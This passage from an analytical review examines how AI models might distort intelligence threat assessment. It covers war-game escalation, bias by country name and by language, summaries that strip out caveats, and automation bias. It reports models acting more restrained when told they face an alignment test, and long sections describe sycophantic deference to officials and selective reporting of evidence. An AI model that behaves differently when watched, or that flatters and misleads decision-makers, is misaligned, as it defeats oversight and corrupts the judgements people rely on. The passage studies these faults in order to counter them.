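With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that. They chose Mistral as a hard case, expecting it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. Yet its starting score of 6.37 was lower than the averages that Rivera and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 (9.78) and GPT-3.5 (20.87), so it may have been a fairly easy case.

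Nobody checked whether the instruction changed the model's view of its rivals, which is the more serious gap for threat assessment. An analyst could safely use the instruction if it only made the model more patient, but if it made the model expect patience from everyone else, it could cause the model to overlook preparations for an attack. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their objectives.

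If a prompt says that a model is being tested for safety, the model may appear more restrained than it will be when an agency's analysts use it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models in its panel became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as people want it to. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important consideration.

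### Forecasting the opponent and reading its intent

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) measured how much force AI models used separately from what they forecast. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action before choosing its own. Payne scored the actions from −95, for complete surrender, to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

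| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Average error in predicting the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 points too aggressive |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 55 points too aggressive |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 43 points too mild |

Claude crossed the nuclear threshold most often, but its forecasts of its opponents' behaviour were almost unbiased. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be milder than they were and still used nuclear weapons in most of its games. Only Gemini was both ready to use force and clearly prone to overestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

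GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. A deadline made losing final, which strengthened the case for force even if the opponent was no more hostile. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

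Some of GPT-5.2's underestimation may reflect which opponents it played. In games without a deadline, it was by far the mildest of the three models, so a forecaster that predicted average behaviour for every player would have underestimated GPT-5.2's two rivals. Claude and Gemini faced more similar mixes of opponents, so the difference between their errors is more informative. However, the sizes of all these errors depend on the numbers Payne assigned to the actions, and the sample is only 21 games.

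A model's average error can also obscure its most serious mistakes. Gemini usually overestimated its opponents, but in two games it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of using nuclear weapons just before GPT-5.2 attacked with them. Both times it cited GPT-5.2's record of making threats without acting on them, much as the false alarm of May 1973 had reassured Israeli intelligence.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o judges an opponent's intent, which is different from predicting the opponent's next move. The researchers gave GPT-4o an experiment that others had run on people. Participants read about a damaging military incident with an unclear cause and judged whether it was deliberate. They were more likely to see hostile intent when the incident killed more people, although an accident can also kill many. GPT-4o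 had the same bias, whether or not the prompt gave it a human character to imitate.

This is direct evidence of a way AI models could inflate threats, but it comes from one older model and one story. The number of deaths had no detectable effect on the decision when several copies of GPT-4o discussed the incident as equals, though it still biased human groups. In the transcripts, the copies focused on the words "without further information" and agreed to wait for more evidence. That would prevent some false accusations, but a group that always asks for more information could be slow to recognise a real attack.

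### Changing the country's name

An analyst may ask a model to play the adversary, for example by asking what North Korea should do in a crisis. If the analyst then treats the answer as a forecast of what North Korea will do, a model that favours force will make the country look more dangerous.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) show that how often models recommend nuclear escalation depends on the name of the country they advise. They put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight newer models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Nearly all of these answers were threats. The rest of the scenario stayed the same, so only the name can explain the differences.

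But a country's name is evidence. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and some of the models' answers cited that promise. A model that treated all nuclear states alike would ignore what is known about them. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the 31% for North Korea is too high, too low or about right.

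The instability of the answers is easier to interpret. The researchers asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An analyst who asks once about North Korea could mistake a chance result for the answer the model usually gives.

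Testing models on invented countries avoids the problem that real names carry information. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave small models accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. Each country appeared in both roles. With real countries, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1. With invented countries, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while the French model Mistral favoured Bretherland most and rated Zhaodong well below neutral. Neither country has a history, so the models could only have been responding to the sound of the names.

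That is clearer evidence of bias than the North Korean figure, but it concerns blame rather than danger. A model can blame a country for an incident without overestimating its army or expecting it to attack. Still, someone who sees a rival's action as unjustified may easily come to see it as hostile, and a model that drafts the account of an incident could encourage this.

Asking a model to be neutral only partly helps. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to ignore which countries were involved, its odds in favour of China fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1 in that experiment. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple instructions did little to remove models' preference for particular national accounts of historical events. When they swapped the countries' labels, the bias sometimes grew, but the models sometimes detected the mismatch.

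### Changing the language

An analyst may question a model about a Turkish document in English or Turkish. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) simulated an invented maritime dispute ten times in each language. Six models played different parties, and another model scored their statements from 0 to 1 for threats and ultimatums. Llama 4's average score rose from 0.65 in English to 0.77 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.87 to 0.76. GPT-4o's hardly changed.

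These results show that Turkish does not always make models more aggressive, but they do not isolate the effect of language on each model. Llama always played the state modelled on Greece and Gemini the one modelled on the United States, so their roles may explain part of the difference. The models also responded to one another, so a change in one could have caused a change in the next. The Turkish briefing used politically loaded Turkish terms, which made it more than a plain translation.

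Bladon and Bent translated whole scenarios and found a similarly uneven pattern. Five of their seven chat models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, but two became less favourable, and the overall shift could have been due to chance. Mistral disfavoured France in English and favoured it in French, but that result is uncertain because in English it put little probability on either of the permitted answers. Prompting in a foreign language may change a model's answer, but an agency cannot assume from this evidence that it will raise or lower a threat estimate.

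### From training text to hostile readings

Training text could plausibly lead a model to overestimate how hostile or strong adversaries are in several ways. For example, news reports cover attacks more readily than quiet days, so a model trained on them might predict that most crises will end in violence. In Nemkova's conflict forecasts, the models raised false alarms about some countries and missed escalations in others, which gives this idea mixed support at best.

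Armed services may stress an adversary's strength in official documents to justify their budgets, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. A model trained on such documents could repeat their assumptions. But it has probably also learned from later histories of the missile gap and the Iraq war, which might make it more sceptical of alarming claims. No published experiment appears to have tested which influence is stronger.

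Rivera and colleagues offer a third possibility, that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they back down. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Elbaum and Panter lowered escalation slightly by adding a summary of escalation research to their prompt, but this is a poor test of the hypothesis. The summary consisted of advice on avoiding misunderstandings, and adding a few dozen words to a prompt is not equivalent to changing a model's training data.

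Rival governments may also shape the text in their own languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that each side in a war spreads its own account, developers train models on both, and a model may then repeat the account that matches the language of the question. The study put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT, Claude and Gemini in 112 languages. Differences between the answers would fit this explanation, but comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training produced them.

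Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat models of seven model families. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat model through preference training and other later adjustments. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral between countries. Later training moved six of the seven families towards the developer's home country or region. All three Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. A split at least as lopsided as six to one would arise by chance about one time in eight.

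If the same holds for judgements of danger, removing alarmist news from the training text would leave much of the problem in place. Whether it does hold is far from certain, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. Later training also does not always make models more prone to escalate. In the 2024 war games, GPT-4-Base took nuclear action far more often than any of the models with preference training.

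Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Researchers could train copies of one model on text with different shares of alarming reports, give each copy the same evidence about real disputes, and compare its probability estimates with what happened.

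## How can AI summaries and drafts strip out doubt, and do analysts notice?

Even a model with no bias about any country can distort a threat estimate. Much of the work agencies give it is sorting other people's reports, shortening them and turning them into drafts, and each step can remove reasons for doubt that a careful reader would have seen in the originals. The harm depends partly on whether the analyst who receives the result notices what is missing.

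### False alarms in triage

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 items in a day and 100 of them (1%) are real warnings. Its AI tool flags 90% of the real warnings, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 items. The analyst receives 90 real warnings and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the flagged items are real.

A tool like this is still worth having. At three minutes an item, reading everything would take 500 hours, while reading only the flagged items takes 29. But an analyst who hears that the tool catches 90% of real warnings may wrongly conclude that a flagged item has a 90% chance of being real. Real warnings are so rare that even if the false alarm rate were halved to 2.5%, only 27% of the flagged items would be real.

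The number of flags can also rise without any change in the threat. If the agency doubles the amount of material it collects of the same kind, the tool will flag about 1,170 items a day, and a chart of daily flags will look like the start of a crisis. In 2002, more frequent satellite photographs misled American analysts about Iraq in much the same way.

Triage can also hide threats. Ten real warnings are among the 9,415 items the tool did not flag, and probably nobody will read those items. The agency could reduce false alarms by making the tool stricter, but that would usually leave more real warnings unread. The ten may also have something in common, such as describing a kind of attack missing from the tool's training data, in which case the tool could miss every report of it.

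### What drops out of a summary

A summary has to leave things out, and caveats are easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them. Yet some intelligence managers have treated summarising as one of the safer uses of AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the policy institutes SCSP and ASPI, describes sceptical managers who banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents.

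Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model summaries with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened a finding by dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing it from past to present tense, or turning it into a recommendation. A summary of an intelligence report might similarly change "three of the five battalions we observed were short of fuel" to "the army is short of fuel".

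DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates, at no more than 20%. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralisation. With medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate was 45% after a plain request and 60% when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' and expert writers' summaries of the same medical articles. The odds of finding a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so the need to be brief doesn't explain the problem. However, a broader claim may still be true, and the study did not check whether the evidence would have supported it.

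A summary can also keep a claim's scope while changing how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, and a model's version gave it as the cause. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average view of 129 people, who often disagreed with one another, better than a typical individual's did.

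The five models in the main experiment changed the expressed certainty in 12.5% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most of them raised it at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not reliably better, and they did not all err in the same direction:

| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain / less certain | X-ray reports paraphrased: more certain / less certain |
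|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 50% / 25% | 20% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (large) | 32% / 24% | 17% / 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% / 20% | 16% / 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% / 31% | 16% / 3% |

GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings twice as often as it strengthened them, but when it changed the X-ray reports, it nearly always strengthened them. An agency would therefore have to test a model on the kind of documents the agency uses. Radiology reports are probably closer to intelligence reports than scientific findings are, because a specialist uses carefully hedged language to describe an ambiguous image of something the model has never seen.

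Removing doubt can also understate a threat. An AI summary could shorten "We have seen no mobilisation, but cloud covered two of the bases" to "there is no mobilisation".

Repeated rewriting can add to the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. An intercepted call could easily go through five rewrites if models translate it, summarise it, draft an assessment from it, edit the draft and shorten the result for a minister.

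Changes were much rarer when models rewrote whole X-ray reports, affecting 2% to 5% of sentences, though the researchers have not validated that measurement against human readers. Even if only 3% of sentences change, a 20-sentence report would have a 46% chance of containing at least one change, assuming the errors are independent.

Telling the models to preserve the original level of certainty, along with two other instructions, cut the share of altered news rewrites only from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so an agency that tracked only the average change would think it had solved the problem. The evidence on technical settings conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that removing the randomness from a model's choice of words cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common.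 The two studies tested different models for different faults, so both may be right.

Summaries may be especially likely to drop doubts expressed in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese videos, found that summaries lost conversational hedges more than formal ones. If the same happens with intercepted calls, a summary would be more likely to drop an officer's "I suppose" than a written "possibly".

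### How models read and write probability words

Even if a summary or draft keeps the word "likely", the reader may interpret it differently from the writer. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with a benchmark drawn from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

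People and models can attach different probabilities to the same word, which can raise or lower an estimate depending on whether the model is reading or writing. If an analyst writes that an attack is "possible", meaning 37%, a model filling in a table of risks may record it as 51%. If the model's own estimate is 51% and it writes "possible", a minister may understand 37%. Petridis and colleagues stress the second error. For example, a safety system that calls a fault "improbable" may reassure its operator more than its own estimate justifies.

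People also disagree about what words like "unlikely" mean. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces a survey in which the median reading of "unlikely" was 20%, plus or minus 15 points.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On this evidence, an agency should not let a small model translate between words and numbers, even though it may be cheap enough to sort reports in bulk.

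A model's reading of a word like "probably" can also depend on what its training data contained about the subject. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people do. But when judging how sure a speaker was, the models depended more than people did on whether the statement was true. A model could therefore read a source's "probably" as less certain than the source meant because the claim conflicts with its training data, even if the source has newer information.

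When a model drafts its own judgement, its hedges are a poor guide to how confident the reader should be. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably match the confidence researchers measured inside the models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a minister would most need the explanation.

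### One report counted several times

Doubt about a report should shrink when a second, independent report confirms it. Suppose the chance of an attack starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report is three times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each independent report then triples the odds, so three of them raise the odds to 3 to 9, then 9 to 9, then 27 to 9, which is a 75% chance. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the odds should stop at 3 to 9, or 25%.

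The same applies to reassuring reports. Three independent reports that each cut the odds to a third should lower the probability from 10% to 0.4%, but three copies of one report should lower it only to 3.6%. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of treating independent warnings as copies, and report 25% when the evidence supports 75%.

People make these mistakes without AI, as they did with the defector behind the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories. But AI can make copies harder to recognise, because a model can reword the same claim every time, while a copied report usually shares phrases with the original. If an agency stores AI drafts with its raw reports, a later search may return both a report and a draft based on it. Anyone who counts them as two sources will put the chance of attack at 50% when the evidence supports 25%. An adversary can exploit the same weakness by planting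 one false claim where several outlets will repeat it.

Agreement between models creates a similar illusion. If three models read one report and all conclude that an attack is coming, their agreement is some evidence of what the report says, but almost none that the report is true. The three readings may not be independent either. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.68)). When the ten traded in a simulated prediction market, they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

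Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

But that figure probably exaggerates the problem. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two people who independently arrive at 70% for each of a hundred questions will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither copied the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect. The market experiment is better evidence, because it shows directly that nine extra copies added no accuracy.

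### Do people catch the errors?

Analysts could correct many of these errors by going back to the original reports, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might keep them from doing so.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether military aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

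People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated rate of switching in response to AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. When the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

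Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only the easier rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

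The cadets had been trained in AI and in making high-stakes decisions, which may explain their better results. But they were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, but cannot show that training caused the remaining gap. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description had little effect on the public. Certifying a tool may therefore lead an agency's trained staff to rely on it more, which helps only if the certification covers the faults that matter.

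Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that people are more prone to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. This is less convincing, because the number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include rounds in which people were already right and had no reason to switch. Rejecting correct advice can still be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes inflated the threat from an Iranian airliner and shot it down. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

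An analyst checking an AI summary has a harder job than the cadets had. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and could settle the easier cases by looking at the picture. An analyst who reads the summary first has not yet formed a view, and nothing on the page shows that a caveat is missing. A missing caveat is likely to cause errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no alert, and the experiment did not cover these errors.

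Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A tool that drops one caveat in fifty may therefore be harder to supervise than one that drops a caveat in every paragraph. Longer answers from the model may not help either. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were accurate.

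*Judgment Under Tempo*, a 2026 essay in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, suggests why a working analyst might stop checking. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply or withhold judgement. These pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error". A missing caveat fits that description, because the draft reads more smoothly without it and nobody complains. Edmondson wants analysts to choose their posture explicitly, which presumably means deciding whether a task calls for speed or depth instead of following the software's defaults.

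In Martin's account, policymakers delegate interpretation to the intelligence service. An analyst who has a model write a summary delegates part of that interpretation to the model. Unlike a policymaker, the analyst can check the work against the original report. If Edmondson is right, analysts in an office under pressure will check less and less.

An AI-generated answer could reach a policymaker before any analyst has seen it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* describes AI platforms that are beginning to let policymakers interact with intelligence instead of waiting for a finished product.

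### Using AI to put doubt back

AI could also restore doubts that people leave out. An essay in The Cipher Brief notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed usually do not accompany the finished document. The essay attributes this to the work of recording them, and argues that AI could make it quick enough to keep a searchable record of each step.

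The best evidence for using AI as a checker comes from the 2026 rewriting study by Belem and colleagues. GPT-5.4 mini detected changes in certainty about as well as an individual person, so a similar model could compare each summary with its source and flag sentences where "may" had become "is". Belem and colleagues propose such a checker but did not test whether it would improve the summaries. It could also be useful on human drafts. Journalists reporting the same scientific findings changed the certainty of 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The journalists may sometimes have had good reasons for these changes.

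*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a design for malware reports that addresses both lost caveats and repeated sources. The model receives a selected set of evidence instead of the raw data. Each item has a confidence label, and the model's instructions require it to cite the items behind each statement. A statement based on uncorroborated evidence keeps that label in the summary, which a person must approve. If three statements cite the same item, the reader can see that they share one source. This would work less well for human sources if the labels identified reports rather than people, because a hundred reports from one defector would look like a hundred separate items.

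There is limited evidence so far that AI systems can reliably produce reports with traceable claims, calibrated confidence and visible disagreements between sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, found no paper showing a system that fully met that standard. In one study it covers, models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on who was behind a complex attack. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) adds that tests on short reports can overstate how well models handle full-length ones, which may contradict themselves on points as basic as how the attackers got in.

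A model could also draft rival explanations, such as reasons other than an attack for moving missile launchers towards a border. This might counter the bias that Friedman found among national security officials, who tended to favour whatever the question proposed. But if several models make similar errors, asking three of them for alternatives may produce much the same list three times. A long list can also mislead. Petridis and colleagues cite a well-established finding that people judge an event more likely when someone spells out the separate ways it could happen. Ten detailed harmless explanations could therefore make an attack seem less likely than the evidence warrants, even if the model found no new evidence for any of them.

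## Do AI models tell decision-makers what they want to hear?

An analyst who asks a model to explain a missile deployment often reveals which explanation they already believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards the user's apparent view more than the evidence warrants. Researchers have found it in most of the models they have tested, though to very different degrees. A sycophantic model inflates the threat for an official who expects an attack and plays it down for one who expects peace.

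### How training rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy to preference training, which relies on people's ratings of answers. The researchers used 23 features of paired answers to predict which answer a rater had preferred, and they were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large model trained for the purpose. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. The ratings also rewarded truthful answers, so training encouraged both sycophancy and truthfulness.

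This can happen even when raters don't want flattery. Someone who believes that an adversary is preparing for war will sincerely think an answer is more accurate if it agrees with them.

Later data suggest that human ratings are only part of the cause. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Ties were the most common result, but otherwise the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was harmless, because the margin was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly disfavoured it. The choice of raters therefore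 matters, and an agency that trained a model on its own officials' ratings would reward the model for satisfying the people whose views it should check.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models become more sycophantic when given information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An agency's system could easily hold such a profile, including an official's past questions and published opinions.

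### How strong the effect is

The best-known measurement of sycophancy in AI models is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. A 2025 preprint of the study also reported that participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

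A drier style would not solve the problem. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, reports that researchers made the delivery more neutral without changing the content, and it made no difference.

The preprint's more relevant finding for intelligence work is that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Analysts have to work out how an adversary sees a situation, and American agencies have repeatedly failed at this even without AI. But the study was about personal quarrels, and nobody has shown that the same omission occurs when the other party is a foreign government.

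*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much an opinion stated without reasons changes a model's answer. The study put 500 questions from each of three datasets to six models, adding phrases such as "I think maybe it's A" or "I think it's not A". The score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times as often the model chose A after the first kind of phrase as after the second, so 0 means no effect. On moral judgements, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about three times as often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times.

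Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, most consistently when the user phrased the opinion as an order. When Llama 4 judged which of two texts was better, its score was 0.28 after a tentative order and 1.83 after a firm one, but stayed near zero when the user phrased the opinion as a question. Senior officials probably give firm orders more often than junior analysts do, so they may get more deference even from a model that doesn't know their rank.

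Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes erred the other way, tending to favor the opposite answer on contested yes-or-no questions when users sounded certain. A contrarian model would falsely reassure hawkish officials and needlessly alarm complacent ones.

### Learning from an official or deferring to one

A model should not ignore an official's opinion, because the official may know something that is missing from the model's reports. Suppose those reports support a 20% chance of attack, or odds of 0.25, and an official then says that an attack is coming. If such officials are 1.5 times as likely to say so when an attack is coming as when it isn't, the odds should rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. A model that moves to 45% has deferred to the official rather than learned from the statement, because that figure would require evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 3.3.

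An official's opinion is worth less if the official has read only the same reports as the model, and worth nothing if the official formed it by reading the model's previous draft.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, developed a way to separate learning from deference without knowing the right answer. They ask a model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely some piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives the estimate that the model's own figures imply:

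P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

The researchers compare this figure with the model's actual answer. They also record its answer when nobody offers an opinion, when an unnamed third party does and when the user does. The third party serves as a control, because anyone's opinion may carry some information. If the model in the example answered 35% after hearing the third party's opinion and 45% after hearing the user's, the second answer would be 18 points above the justified 27%. Eight of those points would come from overreacting to opinions in general, and ten from the opinion being the user's.

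Atwell and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of how conversations would end and to judgements of morality and cultural acceptability. They found robust evidence of sycophancy. It usually increased the error of models that already overreacted to evidence, but it could reduce the error of models that reacted too little. An agency might therefore see a model's accuracy improve because of sycophancy. The method is harder to apply to intelligence, since the view of a minister with access to secret reports may deserve more weight than that of an unnamed third party.

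Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to users is mostly a fault in how models revise their answers in response to any new information. They gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions, each with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers more often switched to the source's.

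The models deferred about equally whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This differs from human flattery, which would presumably stop when the person being flattered couldn't hear it.

If this account is right, suppressing sycophancy may also make a model less responsive to evidence. The researchers tested this with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
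|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus appears much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. In intelligence work, this tendency could leave an estimate unchanged after a good new report arrives, as when Israeli analysts held on to their view of Egypt in 1973. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy reduced both sycophancy and acceptance of suggestions from credible sources. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

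But the trade-off may depend on the remedy. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama worse. They got better results by having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For confident users, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, and they report that models still responded to genuine evidence. O'Brien describes a simpler remedy from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that models are less sycophantic if they first turn the user's statement into a question. An analyst would still have to word the question carefully, because "will they attack?" and "will they hold back?" can produce inconsistent estimates.

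### How true reports can mislead

A model can also mislead an official by choosing which true reports to show. Suppose an adversary is preparing either an attack or an exercise, and each report is either alarming or calm. Three-quarters of reports would be alarming before an attack, but only one-quarter before an exercise. Each alarming report should triple the odds of an attack, and each calm one cut them to a third.

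Two officials each put the probability of an attack at 20%, but one asks the model about a possible attack and the other about a possible military exercise. A sycophantic model picks reports as though the official's suggestion were true. Of eight reports, the first official typically sees six alarming and two calm ones, which raise the probability of attack to 95%. The second sees six calm and two alarming ones, which lower it to 0.3%. Both officials reason correctly if the selection is assumed to be fair, but neither has learned anything about the adversary, because the model would have picked the same reports whatever the adversary was doing.

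Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove more generally that an agreeable reply leaves a group's average belief unchanged if people suggest explanations in proportion to how probable they think them. If a hundred officials each think an attack is 20% likely, twenty will ask about an attack and eighty about an exercise. After one report each, about 35 will have seen an alarming one and raised their estimate to 43%, and about 65 will have seen a calm one and lowered theirs to 8%, so the average is still 20%. But an individual who keeps asking about the same explanation becomes steadily more certain of it.

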